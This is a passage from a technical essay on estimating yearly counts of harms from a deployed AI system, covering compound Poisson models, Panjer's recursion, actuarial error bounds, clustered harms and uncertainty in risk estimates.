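The recursion follows from the Poisson identity behind Stein's method, which states that if Z is Poisson with mean λ, the average of Z h(Z) equals the average of λh(Z + 1). Let M_j be the number of incidents of size j, which is Poisson with mean νf_j. Adding one such incident raises the total by j, so for any bounded function g, the average of M_j g(N) equals νf_j times the average of g(N + j). If g is 1 when its argument is k and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side becomes νf_j P(N = k − j). Multiplying both sides by j and summing over all sizes turns the left-hand side into k P(N = k), because the sum of j M_j is the total, N. Dividing by k gives the recursion.

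For a small example, let ν = 0.5, with one harm in 80% of incidents and two harms in the other 20%. The first three probabilities are

P(N = 0) = e^(−0.5) = 0.607

P(N = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.607 = 0.243

P(N = 2) = (0.5/2) × (1 × 0.8 × 0.243 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.607) = 0.109

Two harms can come from one incident of size 2, with probability 0.061, or from two incidents of size 1, with probability 0.049. These probabilities add up to about 0.109, which matches the last figure.

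The mean here is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. A Poisson distribution with that mean differs in a typical way.

| Total harms | Compound Poisson | Poisson with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| 3 or more | 0.042 | 0.023 |

Clustering makes a year with no harms more likely and nearly doubles the chance of a year with three or more. When harms come in clusters, a run of years without harm is therefore weaker evidence that the expected number is low.

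The amount of calculation doesn't depend on the number of users. Panjer, in *The Aggregate Claims Distribution and Stop-Loss Reinsurance*, says the same of the number of lives in an insured group, and adds that the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Finding the probabilities of all totals up to 150 takes about 11,000 multiplications of earlier results, whereas adding 101 million users one at a time took about 15 billion steps. Once ν exceeds about 745, e^(−ν) is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The developer can then divide the year into shorter periods, calculate the probabilities for one of them, and combine the results.

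### When one incident dominates the total

If incident sizes follow a geometric distribution, each additional harm makes an incident rarer by the same factor. A size distribution is heavy-tailed if its probabilities eventually fall more slowly than they would under any such constant factor. For example, under a power law, the probability of at least y harms might be y^(−1.5). The average incident then causes 2.6 harms, but about one in 32 causes ten or more, one in 1,000 causes a hundred or more, and one in 32,000 causes a thousand or more.

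Under this power law, when two incidents produce a large total, one of them has almost always produced nearly all of it. The probability that at least one of the two causes 1,000 or more harms is about 1 in 16,000, while the probability that both cause at least 500 is about 1 in 125 million. If incident sizes are geometric instead, every way of dividing a given total between two incidents is equally likely, so both usually contribute a substantial share.

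In a year with 20 expected incidents, the probability of a very large total under the power law is roughly 20 times the probability that a single incident is that large. The probability of at least 1,000 harms is then about 1 in 1,500. With geometric sizes it is practically zero, even though the expected totals are similar, at 52 harms under the power law and 60 with geometric sizes.

The variance is not very useful for a tail like this. Under the power law, E[Y²] is infinite, so the variance, νE[Y²], is also infinite. Real incidents cannot harm more people than exist, which makes the variance finite, but its value depends mostly on where the developer sets the limit. If no incident can harm more than a million people, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 280. With a limit of 100 million, it is about 890. The expected total is 52 in both cases, and the developer could not tell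 from an ordinary record of incidents which limit is right.

### How severe language models' errors are

Data on the sizes of AI incidents would help to determine the shape of the tail. Research on language model errors is related but a poor substitute. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Other language models scored every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. For 17 of the 21 models, an exponential distribution was not the best fit to the scores. A stretched exponential fitted 13 of these best, and a truncated power law fitted the other four best. None of the models followed a pure power law.

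Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed but acknowledges that the usual meaning cannot apply to a bounded scale with eight positive scores. Wang uses the term to mean that severe errors are more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Even this is doubtful for some of the models, because a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an ordinary one. Under an exponential distribution, the same share of the remaining errors would reach each successive half-point score, but Wang's estimates for Llama 3.1 8B imply that 39% of the errors scoring at least 2.5 also score at least 3, only 5% of those reach 3.5, and none reach 4.

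Wang's main finding is that models with almost the same error rate can differ in how quickly their errors become rarer as severity rises. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of their answers, but the slopes describing this decline were very different. The difference hardly affects the count of severe errors. Wang's table gives each model about 4,260 expected errors scoring 3 or more per million queries. In the results for all 10,000 questions, Wang fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's slope to all its errors but Ministral-14B's only to those scoring at least 2.5, so the two slopes describe different parts of the severity scale.

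Wang tested a version of the idea that common mild errors can predict rare severe ones, using errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Harder questions had increased errors at every level of severity, which could not be seen in the results on easy questions. The automatic scoring also overcounted severe errors. In a pilot with 100 answers, the scoring models marked about five times as many answers as severe as a human rater did.

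These scores also don't directly measure harm to people. A wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented statute or court case scores 4, whether or not anyone relies on the answer. The scale rates one answer at a time and doesn't account for how many people that answer could affect.

The same scores are compatible with different distributions of victims, so converting scores into victims would need an assumption that could determine the result. Wang's slope comes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become rarer by a constant factor with each additional point of magnitude. Suppose that errors became ten times rarer with each point. If the number of victims rose in proportion to the score, incident sizes would have an exponential tail. If each point meant ten times as many victims, the probability of at least v victims would be proportional to 1/v, an even heavier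 tail than the power law above.

### Incidents that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a compound Poisson model for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, the most capable systems. The model is adapted from insurance, especially cyber insurance, and Y is the size of a loss instead of a number of people. Carpenter and colleagues warn that the analyst must be able to specify the distribution of losses when an event occurs, which "requires knowing something about what could go wrong". Doctors testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is. With frontier AI, no one may have thought of some of the possible events.

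Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. They argue for keeping the groups apart so that the underwriters can give a frightening story a low probability. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

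The estimate for each kind of event is its rate multiplied by its average loss, and the total is the sum over all the kinds that someone has observed or imagined. An analyst who leaves out a kind of event underestimates the mean by νE[Y] and the variance by νE[Y²]. One formula in the body of the paper omits the square, but the proof includes it. For rare, large events, the error in the variance is much worse. In the last row of the table above, leaving out the thousand-victim incident would lower the expected number of harms from 60 to 50 and the variance from 10,050 to 50. The analyst would probably not discover the mistake from past experience, since there is a 90% chance of no such incident in ten years.

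Writing scenarios reduces this error, but nobody can measure how much of it remains. Underwriters also have no real losses to check their figures against, and Carpenter and colleagues note that scenario writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble past ones. The total could therefore be too high for the listed events and still omit the worst one.

Carpenter and colleagues also concede that their model treats catastrophes as independent, although attacks may come in series after someone discovers a new exploit, and damage may spread from power grids to financial markets. A modeller can account for some of this dependence by counting each series as one incident. If 60 single-victim attacks a year come in threes, with each three using the same exploit, they count as 20 incidents of size 3, and the variance of the total rises from 60 to 180. This works only if the modeller can tell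 which attacks share a cause. It also doesn't help with a cause that affects all the incidents in a year, such as a new model with weaker safeguards, because that changes the rate ν.

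## How accurate the compound Poisson approximation is

Panjer's recursion is fast because it works with incidents and ignores which user each one came from. This changes the distribution of the total slightly, even if the developer knows every user's risk and the users are independent. Several theorems bound this error, most of them from insurance, where actuaries have long used the same shortcut.

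### The individual and collective models

*An Appropriate Way to Switch from the Individual Risk Model* (Kuon, Radtke and Reich, 1993) defines two models of an insurer's total claims. The individual model adds up the claims from a list of independent policies, which can differ in risk and claim size. The collective model adds up a random number of claims without listing the policies they come from. The claim sizes are independent draws from a single distribution and don't depend on the number of claims.

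In an AI deployment, each user corresponds to an insurance policy. User i causes an incident with probability p_i, and the number of harms in that incident has distribution G_i. To switch to the collective model, the developer usually gives the number of incidents a Poisson distribution with mean ν = Σp_i and draws the number of harms in each incident from a mixture of the G_i with weights p_i/ν. The total number of harms then has a compound Poisson distribution with the same mean as in the individual model.

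The individual model is much slower to calculate when incidents can have several victims. Adding one user to the calculation, for all totals up to 150, takes about 11,000 multiplications, as many as Panjer's recursion takes for the whole deployment. Adding all 101 million users takes about a trillion, although grouping similar users would avoid most of them.

### Replacing one user

The compound Poisson approximation is equivalent to replacing each user's harm with a compound Poisson total that has rate p_i and size distribution G_i. The sum of these totals has the compound Poisson distribution for the whole deployment, so the error can be studied one user at a time, as in Le Cam's argument for simple counts.

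For a high-risk user with p = 0.003, the two models compare as follows.

| Incidents from this user | Exact probability | Poisson probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9970000 | 0.9970045 | +0.0000045 |
| One | 0.0030000 | 0.0029910 | −0.0000090 |
| Two or more | 0 | 0.0000045 | +0.0000045 |

The exact model gives a higher probability than the approximation only in the middle row, where the difference is p − pe^(−p) = p(1 − e^(−p)). For any event concerning this user's harms, the two models' probabilities therefore differ by at most this amount, which is at most p².

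As with simple counts, the other users don't make this error larger, so replacing everyone in turn gives

d ≤ Σp_i(1 − e^(−p_i)) ≤ Σp_i²

where d is the total variation distance. Gerber proved this bound in 1984, according to De Pril and Dhaene (1992), in *Error Bounds for Compound Poisson Approximations of the Individual Risk Model*. It has the same form as Le Cam's bound, but it holds for any incident sizes, which can differ from user to user.

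A developer often needs only the probability that total harm exceeds a threshold, such as 75 harms. For these probabilities, De Pril and Dhaene halve the bound to ½Σp_i². The table shows why. If any incident would cross the threshold, only the first row matters, and the error is 0.0000045. If it takes two incidents to cross it, only the last row matters, and the error is again 0.0000045 but in the other direction. An error of 0.0000090 would require a threshold that separates the middle row from both of the others, and no threshold can do that.

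### When all incidents have the same size distribution

Like Le Cam's bound, Gerber's grows in proportion to the number of users and is too pessimistic for large deployments. Michel, in *An Improved Error Bound for the Compound Poisson Approximation*, divides it by the expected number of incidents, on the condition that every user's incidents have the same size distribution:

d ≤ Σp_i²/Σp_i

The right-hand side is the risk-weighted average risk.

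The proof relies on incident sizes having the same distribution for every user, so it doesn't matter which users cause the incidents. Given k incidents, the total therefore has the same distribution in both models. The models differ only in the probability of each k, and adding random sizes to the incidents cannot increase that difference. The error is therefore at most the error in a Poisson approximation to the number of incidents. Michel simplifies Barbour and Hall's proof for that approximation.

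This works for any common size distribution, including the power law with infinite variance from the previous section. A heavy tail makes the total hard to predict, but the compound Poisson distribution still approximates the individual model no less accurately.

Hipp takes a third approach, which bounds the error for thresholds without requiring a common size distribution. It uses the largest probability that a related compound Poisson distribution puts on any interval of a given length. This probability falls as the deployment grows, so Hipp's bound grows only with the square root of the number of users. Calculating the bound exactly takes another run of Panjer's recursion, and De Pril and Dhaene doubt that this is worth the effort when the approximation is meant to save time. They give a simpler estimate, which I use in the table below for incidents with one victim each.

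| Bound | Events | Incident sizes | Three-group deployment | With 100 users at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber | Any | Any | 0.09 | 9 |
| De Pril and Dhaene | Thresholds | Any | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Hipp, simple estimate | Thresholds | Any | 0.018 | 2.7 |
| Michel | Any | Same distribution | 0.0015 | 0.15 |

The last column shows the variant where 100 users carry half the risk. Only Michel's bound is useful there, because the others are at least 1.

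The common size distribution is a strong assumption, because a user at risk of self-harm and a user planning an attack would probably cause incidents of different sizes. Michel suggests splitting such a portfolio into groups that each have a common size distribution, then adding up the groups' bounds. If the three groups in the example have different size distributions, the bounds are 0.003 for the high-risk group, 0.00002 for the middle group and 0.0000001 for the low-risk group. The total is still only about 0.003, but in the concentrated variant it is 0.3.

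Splitting users into groups stops helping when there are many small groups. If every user has a different size distribution, each group has one member, and the sum of the groups' bounds is no better than Gerber's bound.

Sometimes no better bound is possible. Suppose one user has a 0.3 risk of causing an incident with one victim, and everyone else's incidents have exactly two victims. The total is odd only if that one user causes an incident, so the exact probability of an odd total is 0.3. The compound Poisson distribution gives 0.226 because it allows for two incidents from that user, which would make the total even again. The error is 0.074 however many other users there are. With 60 expected incidents from a very large number of other users, the risk-weighted average risk would be only 0.0015, so Michel's bound fails here. *A new method for obtaining sharp compound Poisson approximation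 error estimates* (Boutsikas and Vaggelatou, 2010) cites more general counterexamples by Barbour and Utev, in which the error is also of the order of Σp_i². But a developer has little reason to care whether the total is odd, and for most thresholds the error would be far smaller.

### Expected excess over a limit

Insurers often need the average amount by which claims exceed a limit, counting years below the limit as zero. This is the basic price of a contract under which a reinsurer pays everything above the limit. For an AI developer, it could be the expected number of harms beyond what a compensation fund can cover.

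The compound Poisson distribution never understates the expected excess over a limit if each user's rate is p_i. Suppose the limit is ten harms and each incident causes eight. One incident alone stays under the limit, but two together exceed it by six. In general, two incidents together exceed a limit by at least the sum of their separate excesses. A user has the same expected number of incidents in the Poisson model as in the exact model, but can have more than one, so the expected excess is at least as high. Harms from other users use up part of the limit. Once they have used all of it, every further harm counts in both models, so the user adds the same expected excess in each.

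De Pril and Dhaene also prove that the approximation overstates the expected excess by at most ½Σμ_i p_i², half of Gerber's earlier bound, where μ_i is the average number of harms in an incident caused by user i. With one victim per incident, this bound is 0.045 harms for the three-group deployment, whatever the limit. In the concentrated variant it is 4.5 harms, but the actual error is much smaller. For a limit of 75, the expected excess is about 0.06 harms, and the Poisson distribution gives about 0.10.

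The result requires independent users. If harms tend to occur together, the true expected excess can be higher than the approximation.

### Other choices of the Poisson rate

Giving each user the rate p_i matches the expected number of incidents. The rate −ln(1 − p_i) instead matches the probability that the user causes no incident. A third choice, p_i/(1 − p_i), comes from an approximation by Kornya. The last two rates are higher than p_i. De Pril and Dhaene show that both never understate the probability of exceeding any threshold, but this is because they raise the expected total.

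For the concentrated variant with one victim per incident, the true expected total is 60 and the true probability of more than 75 harms is about 1.7%. The three choices give the following results.

| Rate for each user | Expected total | Probability of more than 75 harms |
|---|---|---|
| p_i | 60 | 2.6% |
| −ln(1 − p_i) | 65.7 | 11% |
| p_i/(1 − p_i) | 72.9 | 37% |

In the original three-group deployment, the expected totals are 60, 60.05 and 60.09, so the choice hardly matters.

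The best rate depends on how one measures the error. For threshold probabilities, De Pril and Dhaene find that a rate of −ln(1 − p_i) gives the narrowest range between the lower and upper bounds, as long as p_i is below about 0.63. For the expected excess, a rate of p_i gives the narrowest range.

Yang, Zhou and Zhang (2004), in *The compound Poisson random variable's approximation to the individual risk model*, instead measure the error as the average absolute difference between the true and approximate totals, after pairing the two as closely as possible. They calculate it for groups of users with equal risks. For 100 users with a risk of 0.005 each, the average difference is 0.0015 incidents if the Poisson mean equals the true mean and 0.0013 if it is set to match the chance of no incident. For 100 users with a risk of 0.1 each, the figures are 0.13 and 0.54. Matching the mean is therefore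 nearly optimal when the expected number of incidents in a group is large, while matching the chance of no incident is better when that number is well under one.

For the 100 users at 0.3, the same measure gives about 0.7 harms when each user's rate is p_i, which matches the mean, and 5.7 when it is −ln(1 − p_i). A developer who expects tens of harms should normally use p_i. The rate −ln(1 − p_i) is for harms that can recur independently, as in the previous section.

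### Why the error does not vanish in a large deployment

One might expect the approximation to become perfect as the number of users grows. Kuon and colleagues proved that it does not if the users' risks stay the same. The reason is a mismatch in the variances. If X_i is the number of harms from user i, its variance is E[X_i²] − (E[X_i])². The compound Poisson replacement has variance E[X_i²], without the subtraction. For the whole deployment,

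compound Poisson variance = exact variance + Σ(E[X_i])²

When the number of users doubles and the mix stays the same, every term in this equation doubles, so the ratio of the two variances doesn't change. By the central limit theorem, both distributions get closer to normal distributions with the same mean, but their widths still differ however many users are added. Kuon and colleagues prove that, if the expected totals are equal, the largest error in any threshold probability tends to zero only if the ratio of the variances tends to 1. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the expected claims from each policy stay above a fixed positive number and that claim sizes don't have very heavy tails.

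The compound Poisson approximation was tested on a standard textbook portfolio of 31 policies, with claim probabilities between 0.03 and 0.06, and on a portfolio a hundred times as large. The limit was set near the level that total claims would stay below in 95% of years. The error in the expected excess, meaning the average amount by which total claims exceed the limit, was 18% for 31 policies and still 13% for 3,100.

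Kuon and colleagues keep the risks fixed and add users, so the error settles at a positive value. This is consistent with the usual account, in which the Poisson distribution is good for rare events however many are expected, because that account lets the risks shrink as the expected count grows. *Approximating dependent rare events* (Chen and Röllin, 2013) describes this limit for simple counts, and the error there shrinks with the risks.

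The approximation error for a thousand copies of the three-group deployment would be about 0.0004, the same as for one copy. This is negligible compared with any plausible error in the risk estimates. In the concentrated variant, the error for a thousand copies is also the same as for one, about 0.04.

For the concentrated variant, the Poisson distribution overstates the 95th percentile of the yearly total by about one harm. For a hundred copies of the variant, the error grows to about ten harms, but the expected total is then 6,000.

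Boutsikas and Vaggelatou give an error bound for the case where incident sizes differ between users. If the total is roughly normal, the bound's main term is about 0.24 times the overstatement of the variance divided by the compound Poisson variance. The second term, (Σp_i²)², comes from their method of proof. It is 0.008 for the three-group deployment and 81 for the concentrated variant, so the bound is useful only when Σp_i² is small.

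Kuon and colleagues fix the mismatch by making incidents slightly smaller and slightly more frequent. They multiply the sizes by the ratio of the exact variance to the compound Poisson variance and divide the rate by the same ratio, which gives the correct mean and variance. In the concentrated variant the ratio is 51/60, or 0.85, so the model has 70.6 expected incidents with 0.85 victims each. The method works well for amounts of money but is awkward for counts of people, because it produces fractions of a victim. In the test with 3,100 policies, the correction reduced the error from 13% to 0.7%.

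They got even better results with a binomial number of claims. The ordinary binomial version, which has one trial per policy, would not help an AI developer much. With 101 million users, most of whom have almost no risk, it is practically the same as the Poisson version. Their modified version uses fewer trials to match the variance. For the three-group deployment with one victim per incident, it has about 40,000 trials, the same number Le Cam used in his proof.

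### Households, workplaces and other small groups

So far we have assumed that users are independent. But in practice, two people in a household may use the same account, colleagues may follow the same bad advice, and one attacker may deceive several users. Suppose the 10,000 high-risk users live in 5,000 two-person households, and that if one person's use leads to harm, the other's does too with probability 0.1 instead of 0.003. Each person's own risk is still 0.003, so the expected count remains 60.

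Stein's method can handle dependence between users' outcomes with a small change. For independent users, the method compares the averages of p_i f(N + 1) and X_i f(N), where f is a function chosen for the event of interest. With dependence, the developer first gives each user i a neighbourhood, B_i, containing that user and everyone whose outcome might be linked to theirs. Let V_i be the number of harms outside B_i. The comparison then has three steps.

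1. Replace N with V_i in p_i f(N + 1). This ignores the harms inside the neighbourhood, and each of them can change f by at most one step. The average cost is at most the size of a step times the sum of p_i p_j over everyone in the neighbourhood, including user i.
2. Do the same in X_i f(N), which matters only if user i's use leads to harm. The cost is at most the size of a step times the sum, over the other people in the neighbourhood, of the probability that both their use and user i's lead to harm.
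3. Compare what remains, p_i f(V_i + 1) and X_i f(V_i + 1). If user i is independent of everyone outside the neighbourhood, their averages are equal.

Adding up over all users gives the theorem of Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, which Chen and Röllin state as

d ≤ min(1, 1/λ)(b_1 + b_2) + min(1, 1.4/√λ) b_3

Here b_1 is the total of the sums in step 1, and b_2 is the total of those in step 2. The term b_3 measures how much the outcomes outside a user's neighbourhood help predict that user's outcome. It is zero if each user's outcome is independent of all the outcomes outside their neighbourhood.

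In the household example, b_1 is 0.18, b_2 is 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3, and b_3 is 0. The Poisson distribution is therefore accurate to within 3.18/60, or about 5 percentage points. Nearly all of this error bound comes from b_2/λ = 0.05, which is the average number of other harms in the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen harm.

Lower individual risks would not solve this problem. If each high-risk user had a thousandth of the risk and there were a thousand times as many households, b_1 would become negligible, but b_2 would stay at 3 as long as a harm to one person still meant a 10% chance of harm to the other. Rarity alone is enough to make the Poisson distribution accurate for independent users, but not when harms cluster.

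Chen and Röllin give a related bound for harms that never make one another less likely. If λ is at least 1, the Poisson error is at most the variance-to-mean ratio minus 1, plus twice the risk-weighted average risk. In the example, this bound is also 5 percentage points.

### Counting clusters instead of harms

Chen and Röllin explain the remedy with coin tosses. Suppose someone counts every place in a long sequence where ten heads in a row begin. A run of thirteen heads contains four such places, so these places come in clumps and the Poisson distribution fits their count badly. Counting only the first place in each run removes the clumps, and the Poisson distribution then fits well. The full count is approximately compound Poisson, with a Poisson number of runs and a random number of places per run.

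Let ν_k be the expected number of user clusters with exactly k harms. In the household example, 1.5 households are expected to have two harms. Everyone else is expected to add 57 single harms, so the expected count is 57 + 2 × 1.5 = 60. A compound Poisson distribution with these rates includes the clustering that was counted as an error in b_2.

What remains is an error like b_1, but with larger neighbourhoods. The developer needs a set C_i, large enough that everyone in B_i is independent of everyone outside C_i. If R is the variance-to-mean ratio of the compound Poisson distribution and is below 1.5, a bound from Barbour and Xia's work, which Chen and Röllin restate, is

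d ≤ 2 min(1, 1/((3 − 2R)λ)) Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j

where j runs over C_i. Separate households have no links to one another, so C_i is just the household. R is 1.05, and the bound is about 0.007, compared with 0.05 for the simple Poisson distribution.

The same example has an easier solution because the households are independent. The developer can treat each household as a single policy with a 0.0057 chance of an incident that harms one or two people. Michel's bound, with households and other users as separate groups, is then about 0.006. Stein's method is needed when groups overlap and there are no independent units to use as policies.

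Overlapping groups make C_i larger. Suppose each high-risk user also works with ten other high-risk users, no colleagues live together, and each household and each workplace has its own independent causes of harm. The set B_i contains the user, the other person in the household and the user's ten colleagues. C_i also includes the other person's ten colleagues and the ten people who live with the user's colleagues, for a total of 32 people. The expected number of harms among them is about 0.1, and the bound is at best about 10 percentage points. Neighbourhoods can be far larger for low-risk users, since the expected number of harms among even 10,000 of them is only 0.001.

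### Conditions on the cluster sizes

A good bound requires both a small neighbourhood and steps in f that get smaller as the expected count grows. For compound Poisson distributions, whether the steps get smaller depends on the cluster sizes. One sufficient condition is R below 1.5, as above. Another is that kν_k, the expected number of harms from clusters of size k, never increases with k and tends to zero, so pairs account for no more harms than single-victim clusters, triples for no more than pairs, and so on. The second condition allows more clustering, but Barbour, Chen and Loh's bound for it contains a logarithm, which raises the limit in the household example from 0.007 to 0.03.

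The following cases all have 60 expected harms.

| Expected clusters | R | R below 1.5 | kν_k never increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 with one victim, 1.5 with two | 1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 with geometric sizes, mean 1.5 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 50 with one victim, 1 with ten | 2.5 | No | No |
| 20 with geometric sizes, mean 3 | 5 | No | No |

When both conditions fail, the general bound contains the factor e^ν. For the third row, ν is 51 and the factor is about 10^22, so the bound is useless. But a developer would want to cover cases like a single attacker with ten victims.

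The problem comes mainly from the method of proof. If the attackers are independent of one another and of the other users, the developer can treat each attacker as one policy, and the insurers' bounds apply with no condition on the number of victims. Chen and Röllin also describe later results by Barbour, Utev and Månsson that avoid the factor e^ν if the probability of a cluster falls at least exponentially with its size and single-victim clusters make up more than a negligible share. These results cover the geometric cluster sizes in the last row but not power-law ones. Their constants are complicated, and in 2013 it was still unknown how many of the conditions were necessary.

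None of these bounds is useful when a single cause, such as a change to the model, can affect every user. Each user's neighbourhood is then the whole deployment, in which the expected number of harms is 60. The resulting bound on a probability is 60 or more, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

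## How uncertainty about the risks changes the count

A cause that affects every user is easier to treat as uncertainty about the risks themselves than as a set of links between individual users. Each user's true risk is then a product of three numbers:

p_i = r_i U_i Θ

Here r_i is the developer's estimate for user i, U_i is the user-specific error and Θ is the shared factor. The U_i and Θ are unknown, positive and independent of one another, and each has a mean of 1. Suppose the developer estimates a user's risk at 3 in 1,000. If the user is in a crisis that the developer can't see, U_i might be 3. If the evaluation behind all the estimates overstated the risk by a factor of two, Θ would be 0.5. The true risk would then be 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 in 1,000.

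Because the errors have a mean of 1, the expected count, λ, is the sum of the estimates r_i. Errors specific to each user barely change the spread around λ, but an error shared across users can widen it greatly.

### Errors that affect one user at a time

If each user's use leads to at most one harm, user-specific error has no effect on the distribution of the total. For any fixed Θ, the probability that user i's use leads to harm is the average of r_i U_i Θ over the possible values of U_i, which is r_i Θ. Because X_i can only be 0 or 1, this probability determines its distribution. The users' errors are independent, so their outcomes are also independent given Θ. The total therefore has the same Poisson binomial distribution as if every U_i were 1.

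Suppose each of the 10,000 high-risk users in the three-group deployment has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 with probability 3/4 or 9 in 1,000 with probability 1/4, independently of the others. The average risk is still 3 in 1,000. The expected count is 30 and the standard deviation is 5.5, the same as if the developer knew that every user's risk was 3 in 1,000.

Now suppose that either all 10,000 users have the lower risk or all have the higher one, with the same probabilities as before. Each user's chance of harm is unchanged and the expected count is still 30, but the standard deviation is 35, because there will be either about 10 harms or about 90.

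The expected number of harms depends only on the mean risk, so the developer must enter the mean and not a typical value. If each user's risk is equally likely to be 1 or 9 in 1,000, the mean is 5 in 1,000, and the expected count for 10,000 users is 50 harms. A developer might instead enter 3 in 1,000, because it is three times the lower figure and a third of the higher one, but this would forecast only 30 harms.

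### Repeated harms to the same user

User-specific error does matter if the same user can suffer or cause several harms. Let r_i now be the estimated number of harms from user i, and suppose that the actual number is Poisson with mean r_i U_i. If v is the variance of U_i, the number of harms from this user has variance r_i + v r_i². Adding up over all users gives

Var(N) = λ + v Σr_i²

The variance-to-mean ratio is 1 plus v times the risk-weighted average risk, where each user's risk is measured as an expected number of harms instead of a probability. In the example above, U_i is either 1/3 or 3, and v is 4/3. If every user in the three-group deployment has their own error of this size, the variance rises by only 0.12. In the variant where 100 users account for half of the expected harms, with 0.3 each, it rises from 60 to 72. If all users shared the same error, the variance would be 4,860.

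Even with user-specific error, the total is approximately compound Poisson when each user's expected number of harms is small. The users are independent, so the developer can treat all the harms from one user as a single incident of random size.

### An error that every user shares

Given Θ, the total has mean λΘ and, if the individual risks are small, a variance of almost λΘ. Its overall variance is the average of its variance given Θ plus the variance of its mean given Θ. The average of λΘ is λ. If c is the standard deviation of Θ, the variance of λΘ is λ²c². Therefore

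Var(N) ≈ λ + λ²c²

If the count is exactly Poisson given Θ, it has a mixed Poisson distribution, meaning a Poisson distribution whose rate is uncertain, and the variance formula is exact. Willmot's *Mixed Compound Poisson Distributions* gives a general form of the formula, in which the variance of the count is its mean plus the variance of the Poisson rate. A mixed Poisson distribution is different from a compound Poisson distribution, in which the incidents have random sizes.

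The extra term comes from the covariances between pairs of users. Under a shared factor, the covariance between the outcomes of users i and j is r_i r_j c². In the three-group deployment, a c of only 0.17 produces an average covariance of 10^(−14), which adds about 100 to the variance.

The count's variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + λc², so a developer can ignore the shared factor only if λc² is far below 1. The larger the expected count λ, the smaller c must be to meet this condition.

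| Expected count, λ | Largest c that keeps the variance within 10% of Poisson | Standard deviation ÷ mean, chance only | Standard deviation ÷ mean, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 0.041 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| 6,000 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.500 |

For 60 expected harms, c must be below about 0.04, which roughly means being 95% confident that the overall level of risk is within 8% of the estimate. That would be remarkable precision for a rare harm. At a c of 0.13, the shared factor already adds as much variance as chance does.

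The last two columns show that a larger deployment doesn't eliminate the relative spread of the count. This spread, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, is √(1/λ + c²). The 1/λ term comes from chance and shrinks as the expected count grows, but c² stays the same, so the relative spread tends to c.

Kuba (2025), in *A Note on Mixed Poisson Distributions*, proves the stronger result that the whole distribution of N/λ converges to the distribution of Θ. The average squared difference between N/λ and Θ is exactly 1/λ. For a very large deployment, a forecast of the total is therefore approximately the developer's probability distribution for Θ, scaled by λ.

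Some errors affect only part of the deployment. Suppose each of the three groups has its own independent factor with a c of 0.5. Each group then adds c² times the square of its expected count to the variance, so the total variance is 60 + 0.25 × (10² + 20² + 30²) = 410. With one factor for everyone, it is 60 + 0.25 × 60² = 960. If the users instead form g groups with equal expected counts and independent errors, the variance is 60 + 900/g, which is 69 for 100 groups.

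### A gamma-distributed shared factor

To calculate more than the variance, the developer needs a full distribution for Θ. The gamma distribution is a common choice because it allows any positive value and leads to a simple formula for the count. With a mean of 1 and shape parameter a, its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) e^(−aθ), and its standard deviation is 1/√a. Setting a = 4 gives c = 0.5. The developer is then assuming about a 4% chance that the true risks are more than double the estimates and about a 14% chance that they are less than half.

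The probability of k harms is the Poisson probability with mean λθ, averaged over the gamma density:

P(N = k) = ∫ [e^(−λθ) (λθ)^k / k!] × [4⁴ θ³ e^(−4θ) / 3!] dθ

Collecting the powers of θ leaves a standard integral, and the result is

P(N = k) = [(k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6] × (4/(λ + 4))⁴ × (λ/(λ + 4))^k

This is a negative binomial distribution. For λ = 60, the two fractions are 1/16 and 15/16.

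| | Poisson | Negative binomial, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| Variance | 60 | 960 |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 31 |
| Range containing about 95% of years | 45 to 75 | 15 to 134 |
| 95th percentile | 73 | 118 |

Shared factors with the same c can still give the count different upper tails. Willmot compares the negative binomial with the count that results when the rate has an inverse Gaussian distribution, a distribution on the positive numbers. When both counts have a mean of 60 and a variance of 960, Willmot's formulas give a skewness of 1.45 for the inverse Gaussian version and 1.00 for the negative binomial, so the inverse Gaussian version has a thicker upper tail.

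A log-normal Θ also has a thicker tail than a gamma. With a c of 0.5, the expected count has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 196 under the gamma and 231 under the log-normal. *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (2023) explains that the tail of the count depends on the distribution of the rate, even for very large totals. A developer who cares about extreme years therefore has to consider how wrong the estimates could be, as well as their typical error.

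### More years without harm, and more very bad ones

Shared uncertainty makes a year with no harm more likely. Given Θ = θ, the probability of no harm is e^(−λθ). This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it is convex. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, which gives

P(N = 0) = E[e^(−λΘ)] ≥ e^(−λ)

For instance, suppose λ is 1 and Θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the risks are half the estimate, the probability of no harm rises from 0.37 to 0.61, but if they are 50% higher than the estimate, it falls only to 0.22. The average is 0.41, so the uncertainty lowers the probability of at least one harm from 0.63 to 0.59, even though the expected number of harms is still 1.

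A gamma factor with a c of 0.5 gives nearly the same figure for no harm, and the missing probability reappears at higher totals.

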